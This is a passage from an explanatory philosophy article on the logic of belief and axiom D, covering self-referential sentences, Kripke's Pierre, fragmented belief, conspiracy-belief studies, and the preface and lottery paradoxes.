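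In G ↔ ¬BG, G appears under a negation, so making G true at more worlds can make ¬BG true at fewer. The equivalence has no solution in the one-world model with a loop, because Ann believes G there exactly when G is true, and G would then be true exactly when it is false. The one-world model is also a model of the logics of common knowledge and common belief, so their axioms cannot yield such a G. Therefore, only Ahrenbach's first argument, from what people can say and think, supports the claim about KD45.

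### Dropping positive introspection

One way to keep both self-reference and D is to give up axiom 4. Caie shows that this works for "I don't believe that this sentence is true" using a model with two worlds, each accessible only from the other. The sentence is true at the first world, where Ann does not believe it, and false at the second, where she does. Every world has an arrow leaving it, so her beliefs are consistent. Yamada's model of a believed Moore sentence has the same arrows because Caie's sentence is equivalent to the Moore sentence "this is true and I don't believe it".

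The drawback is that Ann is wrong about her own beliefs at both worlds. At the first she believes that she believes the sentence, and at the second she believes that she doesn't.

Ahrenbach takes this route with two logics that combine belief with knowledge. Both have K and D for belief, K and T for knowledge, the principle that knowledge implies belief, and necessitation. Neither has introspection axioms. Each adds one principle to connect belief with knowledge (Kφ again means that the agent knows φ):

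- Reasonable Löb-Safe Epistemic Doxastic logic has Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ. Whoever believes φ does not believe that she fails to know it.
- Supported Löb-Safe Epistemic Doxastic logic has the weaker Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ. Whoever believes φ does not know that she fails to know it.

Ahrenbach rejects the stronger principle Bφ → BKφ, partly because a cautious person does not take all her beliefs to be knowledge. The principle would also restore axiom 4, because someone who believes that she knows φ also believes that she believes φ. The supported logic contains one direction of Stalnaker's definition of belief, which equates believing φ with not knowing that one doesn't know φ. D is redundant in both logics. The agent knows, and so believes, that she does not know ⊥, so either new principle, with ⊥ substituted for φ, implies that she cannot believe ⊥.

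Both logics block Löb's theorem, but because they keep T and necessitation for knowledge, Montague's proof shows that they become inconsistent once the sentence "Ann does not know this sentence" is added. Ahrenbach verifies safety by finding ordinary Kripke models in which axiom 4 and Löb's theorem fail, but those models do not contain this sentence. The two logics therefore fail the standard Ahrenbach applies to other logics, that they must handle self-referential sentences.

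The definition of "Löb-safe" is too weak. It requires only that each operator lack one of Löb's conditions or have a relation that is not serial. K45 also meets this requirement, but adding Löb sentences to K45 makes every agent believe everything.

### Dropping D, or not requiring agents to believe it

Someone who wants to keep axiom 4 can accept Löb's theorem and drop D, but has to drop axiom 5 as well. The result is provability logic, in which B means "the system proves". Its models are transitive and have no infinite sequence of arrows. Every serial model has such a sequence, which may go round a loop, so D and Löb's theorem never hold throughout the same model.

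Löb's theorem can even help programs cooperate. Ahrenbach describes work by Barasz and co-authors, and later by Critch, on programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma and can read each other's source code. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If it were provable that both cooperate, each would find the proof and cooperate. This conditional is itself provable, so by Löb's theorem it is provable that both cooperate, and therefore they do.

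Dropping D as a theorem does not make anyone inconsistent, though Ahrenbach objects that a logic of belief without D merely describes the psychology of people who sometimes contradict themselves. Suppose a model has two worlds, w and v, and one arrow, from w to v. At v Ann believes everything, including G, so G is false there. At w she does not believe G, so G is true. The relation is transitive, and G ↔ ¬BG holds at both worlds. Ann's beliefs are consistent at w, but there she believes they are inconsistent, because they are inconsistent at v, the only world she considers possible. If we add a third world u, with arrows from w to u and from u to v, she is undecided at w about her consistency. She can never be sure of it at w if the model has no infinite sequence of arrows, because every path then ends at a dead end, which is accessible from w by transitivity.

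Weakening necessitation has much the same result. D remains an axiom, but agents are not required to believe it, so Ann is consistent but need not believe that she is. The model above also shows a gap in Caie's argument that an agent cannot be consistent, closed under logic and positively introspective while believing the equivalence for his sentence. Caie moves from "she does not believe it" to "she believes it" by closure alone, but that step fails at w. It requires axiom 5, or the assumption that she also believes that D and axiom 4 hold of her, which follows by necessitation in KD4.

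Several restricted necessitation rules exist for knowledge. John Myhill applied necessitation only to arithmetical sentences, which excludes sentences about knowledge. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) presents a paradox related to Moore's that defeats this approach, and restricts the rule by a sentence's origin instead of its form. The resulting weakened version of S4, which treats knowledge as a predicate, is consistent with arithmetic. Under any such restriction, an agent no longer believes, or knows, all the principles that describe her.

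### Revising the logic

Caie (2011), in *Paradox and Belief*, keeps the principles about rational belief and gives up part of classical logic. The liar paradox concerns the sentence "this sentence is not true", and some logicians respond to it by denying that every sentence is either true or not true. Caie extends this response to belief, so that it need not be the case that Ann either believes G or does not. Supposing that she believes G still leads to a contradiction, but on this view that doesn't establish that she fails to believe it, so the derivation stops.

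Caie argues only that anyone who gives up classical logic because of the liar paradox should also allow it to fail for statements about belief, because, other things being equal, we should prefer the description of someone's mind that makes her most rational. If each belief is a separate psychological state with its own content, it is hard to see how there could fail to be a fact about whether Ann has it. The proposal fits better with views on which a person's overall state of mind picks out a set of possible worlds, and particular beliefs are ways of describing that state. *Belief and rational indeterminacy* instead places the indeterminacy in the norms, so that it can be indeterminate which beliefs a person is rationally permitted or required to have.

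Of these options, giving up necessitation for D, along with axiom 5, seems to be the smallest sacrifice. The agent can still be consistent, notice what she believes and talk about herself. She loses only certainty about her own consistency, which few people have grounds for anyway.

### Two agents and the limits of complete models

With two agents, a similar impossibility arises without a self-referential sentence. In the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox, described earlier as a belief that D rules out, Ann cannot believe that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. Here, what an agent assumes is their strongest belief. *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* uses the paradox to answer a question in game theory.

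To analyse a game, theorists need to represent what Ann believes about Bob's strategy, what she believes he believes about hers, and so on. Some results about how rational players will play require a complete model, in which each player can assume any statement about the other that is true in some state.

Brandenburger and Keisler prove that no model is complete for its own first-order language, that is, the language with "and", "not", "every" and "some" in which one can describe the model. Every model has a hole, a statement that is true in some state of one player but that the other never assumes. At least one hole lies among these six statements:

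1. A statement that is always true.
2. Bob rules out nothing.
3. Ann believes statement 2.
4. Bob believes statement 3.
5. Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.
6. Bob assumes statement 5.

If there is no hole at the first four, Ann has a state in which she believes statement 4, and statement 5 is true in that state. If Bob can assume statement 5, then statement 6 is true in one of his states. But Ann can never believe statement 6, so there is a hole at statement 6. Part of this follows from counting, since a set always has more subsets than members, so no model has enough states for players to assume every set of states. The theorem goes further, because it applies even when the language can describe only countably many sets.

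The proof depends on "assumes" as well as on D. Complete models exist if players need only be able to believe each possible statement, rather than assume it. One such model gives Ann, for each of Bob's states, a state in which she considers only that state possible, and does the same for Bob. Ann then has a state in which she believes any given statement that is true of Bob in at least one state. Completeness for "assumes" is also easy to get for one player alone, for example by giving Ann one state for every non-empty set of Bob's states. The difficulty arises only when both players must be able to assume each possible statement.

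Complete models also exist for a language that has "and", "or", quantifiers, belief and assumption but no negation. As with common knowledge, the construction works when statements occur only positively. Game theorists who use complete models accept a limit of this kind on what their players can think about. Brandenburger and Keisler left open the problem of finding a logic that always has complete models and can still express rationality, belief in rationality and the other notions that game theory needs.

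In the later paper *A Yabloesque paradox* (2018), Başkent constructs a version of the paradox for infinitely many players in which no belief refers back to itself. Karimi turns a similar version into a theorem of a temporal logic. Başkent also uses a logic that tolerates contradictions to give a model in which the paradoxical statement is true.

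## Whether anyone can hold contradictory beliefs

Standard logics of belief allow an agent either no contradictory beliefs or every belief at once. Real people may fit neither description, and whether they do is a question of fact. The answer depends on which of these states one has in mind:

- A contradictory pair: Ann believes that it is raining and also believes that it is not, B_a p and B_a ¬p.
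- A contradictory conjunction: Ann believes the single proposition that it is raining and not raining, B_a(p ∧ ¬p).
- An inconsistent set: Ann has several beliefs that cannot all be true, although no two of them contradict each other.

Given axiom K and necessitation, an agent in any one of these states is in all of them, but actual people can be in some without being in the others. Hardly anyone denies that people have inconsistent sets of beliefs, since nobody can check all her beliefs against each other. For example, an author may believe every claim in her book and also believe that the book contains a mistake somewhere (the preface paradox). So K, necessitation and D cannot all be true of actual people, and the dispute is about whether someone can believe both p and not-p, or believe their conjunction.

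Believing both p and ¬p is also different from believing p and not believing p. David Armstrong argues in *Further Considerations about Belief*, a chapter of his 1973 book *Belief, Truth and Knowledge*, that a person can believe both p and ¬p. Borderline cases perhaps aside, Ann cannot both believe p and not believe p, because B_a p ∧ ¬B_a p is a contradiction in our description of her and so is false whatever her psychology is like.

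### Aristotle's argument

The oldest argument that nobody can hold contradictory beliefs comes from Aristotle, in *Aristotle's Metaphysics*, Book IV (also called Gamma). It has three steps:

1. Contrary attributes cannot belong to the same subject at the same time.
2. A belief that contradicts another belief is contrary to it.
3. So nobody can believe at one time that the same thing is and is not, because he would then have contrary attributes.

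Some people thought that Heraclitus had said such things. Aristotle answers that a man need not believe what he says.

The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz criticized this argument in a 1910 article, published in English as Lukasiewicz (1971), *On the Principle of Contradiction in Aristotle*. The weak point is step 2. For Aristotle, contraries are the things farthest apart in an ordered series, as black and white are among the greys. To place beliefs in such a series, he ranks them as more or less true, but truth has no degrees. According to Łukasiewicz, Aristotle also examines propositions when he should be examining states of mind. Two contradictory propositions cannot both be true, but it doesn't follow that one person cannot believe both. Aristotle claims, for instance, that whoever thinks the good is bad must also think that the good is not good. Łukasiewicz replies that this holds only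 if the person thinks about it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction* finds a simpler mistake in the argument, a confusion between believing ¬p and not believing p. If these were the same, believing both p and ¬p would amount to B_a p ∧ ¬B_a p, which is impossible. But the step from B_a ¬p to ¬B_a p is axiom D, so on this reading the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove.

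Łukasiewicz concludes that the principle that nobody can hold contradictory beliefs could at most be an empirical law, and that nobody has established it as one. He quotes Edmund Husserl, who asked whether anyone had investigated people confused by fallacies, the insane, patients delirious with fever, or animals. He also cites Hegel, who held that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same time. One can always defend the law by insisting, as Aristotle did about Heraclitus, that such people don't believe what they say, but Łukasiewicz points out that each added hypothesis of this kind makes the law less probable.

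Aristotle also argues from action. People don't walk into wells, so they evidently think that falling in is worse than not falling in, and don't also think that it isn't. This is a good reply to Aristotle's intended opponent, who claims to believe that everything is both so and not so. It doesn't show that a person can't hold one pair of contradictory beliefs about something else.

### Davidson on interpretation, Marcus on the impossible

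Donald Davidson's argument starts from how we find out what other people believe, which is by making sense of what they say and do. If a visitor points at the rain and says "it is dry", we suspect he has misunderstood the word before we credit him with a bizarre belief. Davidson thinks this is more than a useful habit, since a state counts as a belief only because of its place in a largely rational pattern of other beliefs, desires and actions. O'Brien (2006), in *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, describes the resulting constraint that we can interpret a thinker only if a good proportion of her beliefs are rational, and for Davidson rationality includes logical consistency.

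"A good proportion" leaves room for exceptions, and Davidson accepts some. In "Deception and Division" he distinguishes believing two contradictory propositions from believing a contradiction. He accepts that people do the first, and supposes that when they do, a boundary in the mind separates the two beliefs. His argument therefore rules out widespread contradiction among a person's beliefs but allows a few contradictory pairs.

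O'Brien thinks that even the weaker requirement is too strong. He imagines a community, Gullible, whose members feel morally bound to believe whatever anyone tells them, and so have contradictory beliefs on many subjects. We can understand them perfectly well once we know their moral code. A follower of Davidson might wonder whether the Gulliblians believe what they hear or just politely agree with it. If one neighbour tells a Gulliblian that there is a well in the path and another tells him that there isn't, he can't act on both beliefs when he walks there. The example therefore works best for beliefs that seldom guide action, such as beliefs about distant history.

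As Olsson recalls in *Barcan Marcus on Belief and Rationality*, the modal logician Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that nobody can believe anything impossible. On her account, to believe something is to be disposed, in suitable circumstances, to act as if a certain possible state of affairs obtained. There is no possible state of affairs in which it is both raining and not raining, so Ann cannot believe that it is. If someone claims to believe something that turns out to be impossible, Marcus thinks they should admit that they only thought they believed it, just as people admit that they only thought they knew something when it turns out to be false.

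This rules out believing a contradictory conjunction. It also rules out impossible beliefs that contain no "and", such as the belief that red is not a colour, an example from *Believing the Self-Contradictory* (1982). By itself, it doesn't rule out a contradictory pair of beliefs, such as the belief that it is raining and the belief that it is not, because each could be true on its own.

Marcus's view is hard to accept when applied to mathematics. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a small set of logical laws, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that one of them led to a contradiction. If Marcus is right, Frege never believed that law. It seems much more natural to say that he believed it and relied on it, but was wrong.

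### Ordinary cases

Richard Foley's 1986 paper "Is It Possible to Have Contradictory Beliefs?" argues that it is. One reason to expect this is that people pick up beliefs at different times and from different sources, and no mental process compares each new one with all the rest. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, argues that inconsistency can arise even in a reasoning system that works well, because it is generally better to draw on an inconsistent body of beliefs than to force the whole of it to be consistent.

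The usual example of contradictory belief is self-deception. A man finds a lump, makes his will, avoids his doctor, and assures everyone, apparently sincerely, that he is in perfect health. The traditional description is that he believes both that he is ill and that he is not. The philosophers da Costa and French defend this description against critics who find no real conflict in such cases. The critics can answer that he believes he is ill and merely wishes otherwise, or that he suspects he is ill without believing it. His behaviour fits each description about equally well, so such examples rarely convince anyone who thinks contradictory beliefs are impossible.

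### Kripke's Pierre

Saul Kripke published a sharper example in 1979. Pierre grows up in France and speaks only French. From what he hears about a famous city called "Londres", he sincerely says, "Londres est jolie." Later he moves to an ugly neighbourhood in London, which he and his neighbours rarely leave. None of them speaks French, so he learns English as a child would, by talking to them. He learns to call the city "London", and since he dislikes what he sees, he says, also sincerely, "London is not pretty." He doesn't take back what he said in French, because he assumes that Londres is some other city.

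Two principles turn this story into a puzzle. By the disquotation principle, a competent speaker who sincerely assents to a sentence believes what it means. By the translation principle, a correct translation of a true sentence is also true. Disquotation in French gives "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie", and translation then gives "Pierre believes that London is pretty." Disquotation in English gives "Pierre believes that London is not pretty", so he has contradictory beliefs.

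Yet Pierre may be a leading logician who would never let a contradiction pass. He cannot discover by reasoning alone that one of his beliefs is false, because he lacks a piece of geographical information. It therefore seems wrong to accuse him of inconsistency.

Theodore Sider's handout *Kripke's puzzle about belief* sets out a more damaging version, in which Pierre also refuses to assent to the English sentence "London is pretty". If a competent speaker who refuses to assent to a sentence does not believe what it means, then Pierre does not believe that London is pretty, even though he does believe it. This gives the contradiction B_a p ∧ ¬B_a p, so here the principles must be at fault. Kripke also gives an example that needs no translation. Peter hears of Paderewski the pianist and of Paderewski the politician, doesn't realise that they are the same man, and believes that only the pianist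 has musical talent.

Many replies blame the step from what Pierre says to what we report him as believing. Robert Brandom is one of those who do so. Jacobson-Horowitz (2005), in *Disquotation and Proper Names*, agrees that this is the weak link but not with his account of why it breaks. Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, offers a diagnosis that fits possible-worlds models very well. He describes a world that matches everything Pierre believes:

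- The authorities there made Bristol beautiful and renamed it in honour of one Sir Ogdred Londer. The French call it "Londres", and Pierre heard about its beauty while he was in France.
- London, meanwhile, fell into decay until only slums remained. The French had no reason to mention it, and Pierre later moved there.

If someone convinced Pierre that this was the actual world, he would find that it fit everything he believed. In the models, this world is accessible to him, so he satisfies D. But London is not pretty in that world. Lewis concludes that when we truthfully say "Pierre believes that London is pretty", the words after "that" do not give the content of his belief. The belief is about whatever plays the role in his life of the city he heard of in France, and he does not know that London plays it.

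One could object that the Bristol world doesn't fit Pierre's beliefs, since he believes that London is pretty and in that world it isn't. Lewis replies that the world does fit if we are describing only what goes on in Pierre's head. If we are also describing his relations to the actual city, Lewis says, Pierre may well have contradictory beliefs, but there is no reason skill in logic should help him find them.

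Nathan Salmon accepts that Pierre holds contradictory beliefs, but does not blame him for it. On Salmon's view, people believe propositions under different guises, or ways of thinking of the objects involved. Under one guise Pierre believes that London is pretty, and under another he believes that it is not. According to *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation*, a popular response to the puzzle is that people do sometimes hold contradictory beliefs.

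Whether Pierre refutes D therefore depends on how one individuates beliefs. Epistemic logic models the agent's own point of view, so Lewis's description is the natural one there. If beliefs are relations to actual cities, D can fail even for a perfect logician, who may know one city by two names without realizing it.

### Believing a contradiction with open eyes

The philosopher Graham Priest reports that he believes some contradictions, meaning that he believes a sentence, its negation, and the conjunction of the two. One example is the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". There are strong arguments that it is true and strong arguments that it isn't, and Priest accepts both conclusions together. Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), flatly rejects true contradictions: "No truth does have, and no truth could have, a true negation." He concedes that he cannot defend this claim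 against someone who questions so much of logic.

Lewis's claim is about what can be true. If he is right, Priest is mistaken in thinking that the liar sentence is both true and false, but he still believes a contradiction. Anyone who denies this has to say that Priest doesn't believe what he says. Priest has argued for the view for decades, drawn conclusions from it and developed a logic to suit it, and we normally accept much less as evidence of belief. The best argument on the other side is Marcus's, that nothing would count as acting on such a belief. This is persuasive for most contradictions, but less so for the liar sentence, because a belief about it affects little except what one writes about logic.

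Even Priest respects Armstrong's boundary, since he distinguishes accepting ¬p from rejecting p and holds that nobody can accept and reject the same thing. He also believes only some contradictions. He does not think, for example, that there both is and isn't a well in the path. He is therefore a counterexample to both forms of D, and also to the standard models, in which he would have to believe everything.

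### A mind in pieces

Unlike Priest, most people with conflicting beliefs give one of them up once they see the conflict. Lewis uses himself as an example. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton, New Jersey, ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three.

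Lewis did not therefore believe everything, and he says that he did not believe the conjunction of the three either. He explains that his beliefs formed overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations. One contained the belief about the street, another contained the belief about the railroad, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent and closed under classical logic, but he never reasoned from both at once. When he put them together, he immediately changed his beliefs and came to think that the street and the railroad both run roughly northeast–southwest.

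The example contains a contradictory pair as well as an inconsistent set. If the street is within 20 degrees of east–west, and the railroad is within 20 degrees of the street, then the railroad is within 40 degrees of east–west and so at least 50 degrees from north–south. So according to one fragment the railroad does not run roughly north–south, and according to the other it does.

Robert Stalnaker develops a similar view in *Inquiry* (1984). He takes a belief state to be a set of possible worlds that explains how a person is disposed to act, and holds that one person can be in several such states at once, each guiding action in a different kind of situation. The person may then believe φ in one state and ψ in another without believing their conjunction in any. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turn the idea into a decision theory that gives a person separate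 degrees of belief for each condition under which they have to choose.

Whether D holds for a fragmented believer depends on what counts as a belief of the whole person. Lewis counts a belief as his if it belongs to at least one fragment. Then ¬B_a ⊥ holds, because no fragment contains a contradiction, but the pair form of D fails, and so does agglomeration. Bold distributed belief treats a group of people who disagree in the same way. One could instead require a belief to belong to every fragment. Both forms of D then hold, but Lewis would have had no belief about which way Nassau Street ran, although he would have answered without hesitation if asked. He accepts this as a legitimate notion, but it leaves out things that a person explicitly affirms. Another option is to consider only the fragment in use at a given moment, which always satisfies D. D therefore holds for each fragment, but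 its pair form holds for the whole person only if we stop counting some of her sincere opinions as beliefs.

If the only evidence for a boundary in someone's mind is that her beliefs conflict, fragmentation can also become one of the supporting hypotheses that Łukasiewicz complained about. There is better evidence in Lewis's case, because the conflict disappeared as soon as he considered the three beliefs together. A boundary does not explain the case of Priest, who is aware of both halves of the contradiction, or that of Pierre, who could consider all his beliefs together and still find nothing wrong.

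### Dead and alive

Psychologists have looked for contradictory beliefs among people who believe conspiracy theories. *Dead and Alive* (Wood, Douglas and Sutton, 2012) asked 137 psychology students at a British university to rate their agreement with various theories from 1 to 7. Three incompatible theories concerned Princess Diana: that a rogue cell in the British secret service killed her, that business enemies of the Fayed family killed her, and that she faked her own death. The more students agreed that she had faked her death, the more they tended to agree that business enemies had killed her (r = .25). The correlation between the faked-death and rogue-cell theories was weaker and not statistically significant (r = .15, p = .075).

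Wood and colleagues ran a second study, with 102 students, within six weeks of the announcement that American forces had killed Osama bin Laden. Students who agreed more strongly that he was still alive also tended to agree more strongly that he was already dead before the raid (r = .21). Once the researchers controlled for belief that the American government was hiding something, agreement with one theory no longer predicted agreement with the other. They concluded that people who distrust the official story endorse several contradictory accounts at once.

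The average ratings are evidence against this. The mean for the faked-death theory was 1.52 out of 7, and even the students who rated it above the minimum gave the rogue-cell theory a mean of only 3.47, below the midpoint of 4. In the second study, both theories averaged just over 3 on a scale from 1 to 6. Those ratings also combined agreement with how plausible, coherent and worth considering each theory seemed, and a person can consistently find two rival theories worth considering. Hagen (2018) criticised the conclusion in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Beliefs Systems*, and remarked that two of the study's authors had since recognised problems with the general theory behind it without acknowledging the problem with their own study.

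A correlation describes how ratings vary from person to person, so it can be positive even when nobody agrees with both theories. Suppose ten people rate two incompatible theories from 1 to 5. Eight trust the official story and give both theories 1. Of the other two, one gives the first theory 4 and the second 2, and the other gives the first 2 and the second 4. The correlation is about .52, although each of the ten rejects at least one theory.

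van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, tested whether something like this had happened. They ran four studies with 7,641 adults in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, using 28 pairs of contradictory theories in all, some of them repeated between studies. They also asked participants whether they believed the official version of each event. The table gives the correlations after combining the four studies.

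| Participants | Correlation between contradictory theories |
|---|---|
| All | .40 |
| Those who believed the official version | .43 |
| Those who disbelieved it | −.13 |
| Those who disbelieved it, cases where someone is either dead or alive | −.25 |

The positive correlation came mostly from people who rejected both theories. In the first study, the 224 participants who disbelieved the official account of Diana's death rated the theory that the government killed her 3.68 out of 5 on average, and the theory that she faked her death 1.31. The exceptions mostly involved theories that contradict each other less sharply. Dutch participants who rejected the official view of climate change were more likely to agree that it isn't happening if they also agreed that it is happening but humans don't cause it (r = .33). Some of the groups were very small. For example, only 29 people doubted the official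 account of Elvis Presley's death.

The negative correlations don't by themselves show that people notice when their beliefs conflict. Suppose that two rival theories each convince one person in five, that the two beliefs are independent, and that people reject the official story only if they accept at least one of the theories. Among those who reject it, anyone who doesn't accept one theory must accept the other. The correlation between the two beliefs in this group is therefore −.8, even though nobody rejected one theory because it conflicts with the other, and one in nine accepts both.

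Counting the people who agree with both theories is more informative. Van Prooijen and colleagues found some, though in low proportions. But someone who ticks "agree" twice may mean only that each theory is quite likely, or may not have read the questions carefully. No participant had to rate a statement such as "Diana is dead and she is alive", so the studies are evidence about contradictory pairs, not contradictory conjunctions.

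## Whether rational beliefs must be consistent

Anyone who defends D as a norm of rational belief has to explain what is wrong with breaking it. The arguments concern one agent at a time, so Bφ again stands for B_a φ.

### What might be wrong with inconsistent beliefs

The simplest argument that rational beliefs must be consistent is that inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true, so anyone who has them is wrong about something. She could in principle work this out just by thinking about what she believes, whereas an ordinary mistake can be bad luck, such as believing a misprinted timetable.

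Another argument is that inconsistent beliefs can fail to guide action. If Ann believes that her train leaves at nine and also believes that it doesn't, her beliefs don't help her decide when to leave home.

In *Knowledge and Belief*, Hintikka calls an inconsistent set of beliefs indefensible. Once somebody has shown Ann that her beliefs are inconsistent, she has to give up at least one of them or be unreasonable. This norm doesn't blame people for contradictions that nobody has pointed out, so it avoids much of Cherniak's objection that nobody could check all their beliefs against each other.

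Niko Kolodny denies that there is any reason to be consistent as such. As Daoust (2020) describes his view, what matters is whether beliefs are true or likely on the evidence, and consistent beliefs can all be false. Kolodny can still criticise Ann's beliefs about the train. Easwaran (2015) explains in *Dr. Truthlove* that on this view a person's evidence can support at most one of two contradictory beliefs, so the other is a mistake regardless of the contradiction. But if evidence can support every belief in an inconsistent set, as two well-known puzzles suggest, then on Kolodny's view nothing is wrong with holding them all.

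### The preface and the lottery

Academic authors often thank their colleagues and take responsibility for any remaining errors. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, points out that some go further and say that there are errors, as R. L. Wilder did in a 1952 textbook. Suppose a book makes the claims s₁ to sₙ. Its author has researched each claim and believes it. But readers found mistakes in all her earlier books, so she also believes that at least one claim in this one is false:

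¬(s₁ ∧ … ∧ sₙ)

The author knows that these n + 1 beliefs cannot all be true. Yet she has good evidence for each, and an author who was sure that she had made no mistakes would seem arrogant.

No two of her beliefs contradict each other, so the pair form of D permits them. In KD45, however, agglomeration implies that she also believes s₁ ∧ … ∧ sₙ, which she denies in the preface. The paradox is therefore a problem for D and agglomeration together. One can give up either, or deny that the author has all of these beliefs.

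Makinson's tentative answer was that each of her beliefs is rational but the set is not. He admitted the awkward implication that she must give up a rational belief to have a rational set. *The preface paradox dissolved* (1987) describes this as a duty to give up what she has a right to keep. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), Makinson accepted that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and proposed criteria for deciding when to keep them.

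Henry Kyburg published the lottery paradox in 1961. A fair lottery has ten tickets, and exactly one will win. Ticket 1 has a 90% chance of losing, and the chance would be higher with more tickets. If 90% is enough for Ann to believe that ticket 1 will lose, she should believe the same of the other nine. But she also believes that one of the ten will win, so her beliefs cannot all be true. Kyburg accepted all of these beliefs as rational and rejected agglomeration, the principle that someone who believes two things should also believe their conjunction.

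The lottery argument is easier to resist than the preface argument. One can say that odds alone never justify a belief, so Ann should believe only that each ticket will probably lose. This reply doesn't work for the preface, because the author has checked each of her claims. If the possibility of error ruled out believing them, it would rule out most of what people now believe.

### Belief as high probability

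Both puzzles are easy to state if belief is a high degree of confidence, an idea philosophers call the Lockean thesis, after John Locke. Let P(φ) be the probability the agent gives to φ, and suppose she believes φ exactly when P(φ) is at least some threshold t.

A threshold t above 1/2 excludes contradictory pairs of beliefs. If P(φ) and P(¬φ) were both at least t, their sum would be at least 2t. But they add up to 1, so t would be at most 1/2.

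A similar calculation applies to larger sets:

1. Suppose she has n beliefs, each with probability at least t. Each is then false with probability at most 1 − t.
2. The probability that at least one of them is false is therefore at most n(1 − t).
3. If n(1 − t) is less than 1, there is some probability that all n are true, so they are consistent.

| Threshold | Number of beliefs that are always consistent together |
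|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

With t = 0.9 and ten tickets, "ticket 1 will lose" has probability 0.9 and so reaches the threshold, and the same is true for each of the other nine tickets. "One of the tickets will win" has probability 1. Ann therefore has eleven beliefs that cannot all be true. She doesn't believe their conjunction, or even that tickets 1 and 2 will both lose, which has probability only 0.8.

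The preface paradox works in the same way. Easwaran notes that someone with a confidence of 0.99 in each of two claims may be only 0.98 confident in both together, and only 0.97 in three. With a hundred such claims, the laws of probability allow confidence in the conjunction to be as low as 0. If the errors are independent, a book with 459 such claims contains at least one error with a probability just above 0.99. If the threshold for belief is 0.99, its author then believes every claim in the book and also believes the preface's statement that at least one of them is false.

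Raising the threshold only makes the inconsistent sets larger. For any t below 1, a big enough lottery produces one.

### A logic with D but without agglomeration

van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, study the logic of such beliefs. They define Bφ as P(φ) > c, so a belief has to exceed the threshold c and not merely reach it. They also treat knowledge as probability 1. Their title comes from a calculation about betting. Suppose Ann can pay p dollars for a chance to receive q dollars if φ is true. Her expected profit is q·P(φ) − p, which is positive exactly when P(φ) is greater than p/q. So if c = p/q, she believes φ exactly when she expects to gain from the bet.

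The two forms of D are equivalent in every normal modal logic, but not here. The form ¬B⊥ holds at every threshold, because a contradiction has probability 0. The pair form, Bφ → ¬B¬φ, holds only if c is at least 1/2. If c is 0.4, Ann believes that a fair coin will land heads and believes that it will land tails, but she doesn't believe that it will do both. Van Eijck and Renne also find such low thresholds strange because Ann would believe anything whose negation she did not believe. They concentrate on thresholds of 1/2 or more.

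At those thresholds, belief satisfies both forms of D and both introspection axioms. Introspection holds because Ann's probabilities depend only on her information, which is the same at all the worlds she cannot tell apart. She also believes every tautology, and if she believes something, she believes whatever she knows to follow from it. But belief doesn't satisfy axiom K or agglomeration. For example, suppose that three horses have equal chances in a race and c is 1/2. Ann believes of each horse that it will lose, since this has probability 2/3. She doesn't believe that horses 1 and 2 will both lose, since this has probability 1/3.

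Kripke models cannot represent Ann's beliefs about the race, because agglomeration holds in all of them. Van Eijck and Renne instead use neighbourhood models, which give each world a list of the propositions she believes there, each represented as a set of worlds. The two forms of D are different conditions on this list. ¬B⊥ requires that it not contain the empty set, while the pair form requires that it never contain both a set and its complement. Van Eijck and Renne do not require agglomeration, under which the list would have to contain the overlap of any two sets on it.

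Some lists satisfy all the principles above but do not match any assignment of probabilities. Van Eijck and Renne adapt an example from Walley and Fine, which one can restate as a story about a parcel that will arrive on one of seven days. Ann believes seven statements, each of which names three possible days:

127, 135, 146, 236, 245, 347, 567

So she believes that the parcel will arrive on day 1, 2 or 7, that it will arrive on day 1, 3 or 5, and so on. She also believes whatever follows from any one of these statements, and nothing else. Any two of the statements have a day in common, so she has no contradictory pair of beliefs. But each day appears in three statements, so the probabilities of the seven statements add up to 3, and at least one statement has a probability of 3/7 or less. The opposite statement, which names the other four days, then has a probability of at least 4/7. Ann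 believes the less probable of the two and not the more probable one, so no probability threshold separates what she believes from what she doesn't.

To exclude such cases, the logic needs a further principle, which comes from a theorem of Dana Scott. Suppose Ann is certain that at least as many statements are true on a second list as on a first list of the same length. If she believes one statement on the first list and does not believe the negation of any of the others, she must believe something on the second. In the parcel example, three of her statements and four of their negations are true whatever the day, so she would have to believe one of the negations. Wolfgang Lenzen used Scott's work in 1980 to prove that a logic of this kind is complete when the threshold is 1/2. Van Eijck and Renne leave the question open for other thresholds.

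### The argument from accuracy

The threshold view describes a kind of belief that can be inconsistent, but it doesn't show that such beliefs are rational. Easwaran offers an argument that they are, based on nothing more than the value of being right. His Dr. Truthlove loves believing truths and hates believing falsehoods. Suppose each true belief gains her r points and each false one costs her w points, while having no belief scores nothing. If she gives φ probability P(φ), her expected score from believing it is

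r·P(φ) − w·(1 − P(φ))

This is positive exactly when P(φ) is greater than w/(r + w). If an error is nine times as bad as a truth is good, the threshold is 0.9.

Believing both φ and ¬φ always scores r − w, because exactly one of them is true. If w is greater than r, this is negative, and Ann would do better to believe neither. A belief in ⊥ always scores −w. Accuracy therefore supports D in both forms, but it doesn't support consistency in general. Suppose r is 1 and w is 8, which makes the threshold 8/9. In the ten-ticket lottery, Ann believes of each ticket that it will lose and believes that one will win. These beliefs are inconsistent, but whichever ticket wins, ten of them are true and one is false, so she scores 10 − 8 = 2. If she had no opinion about any ticket and believed only that one would win, she would score 1.

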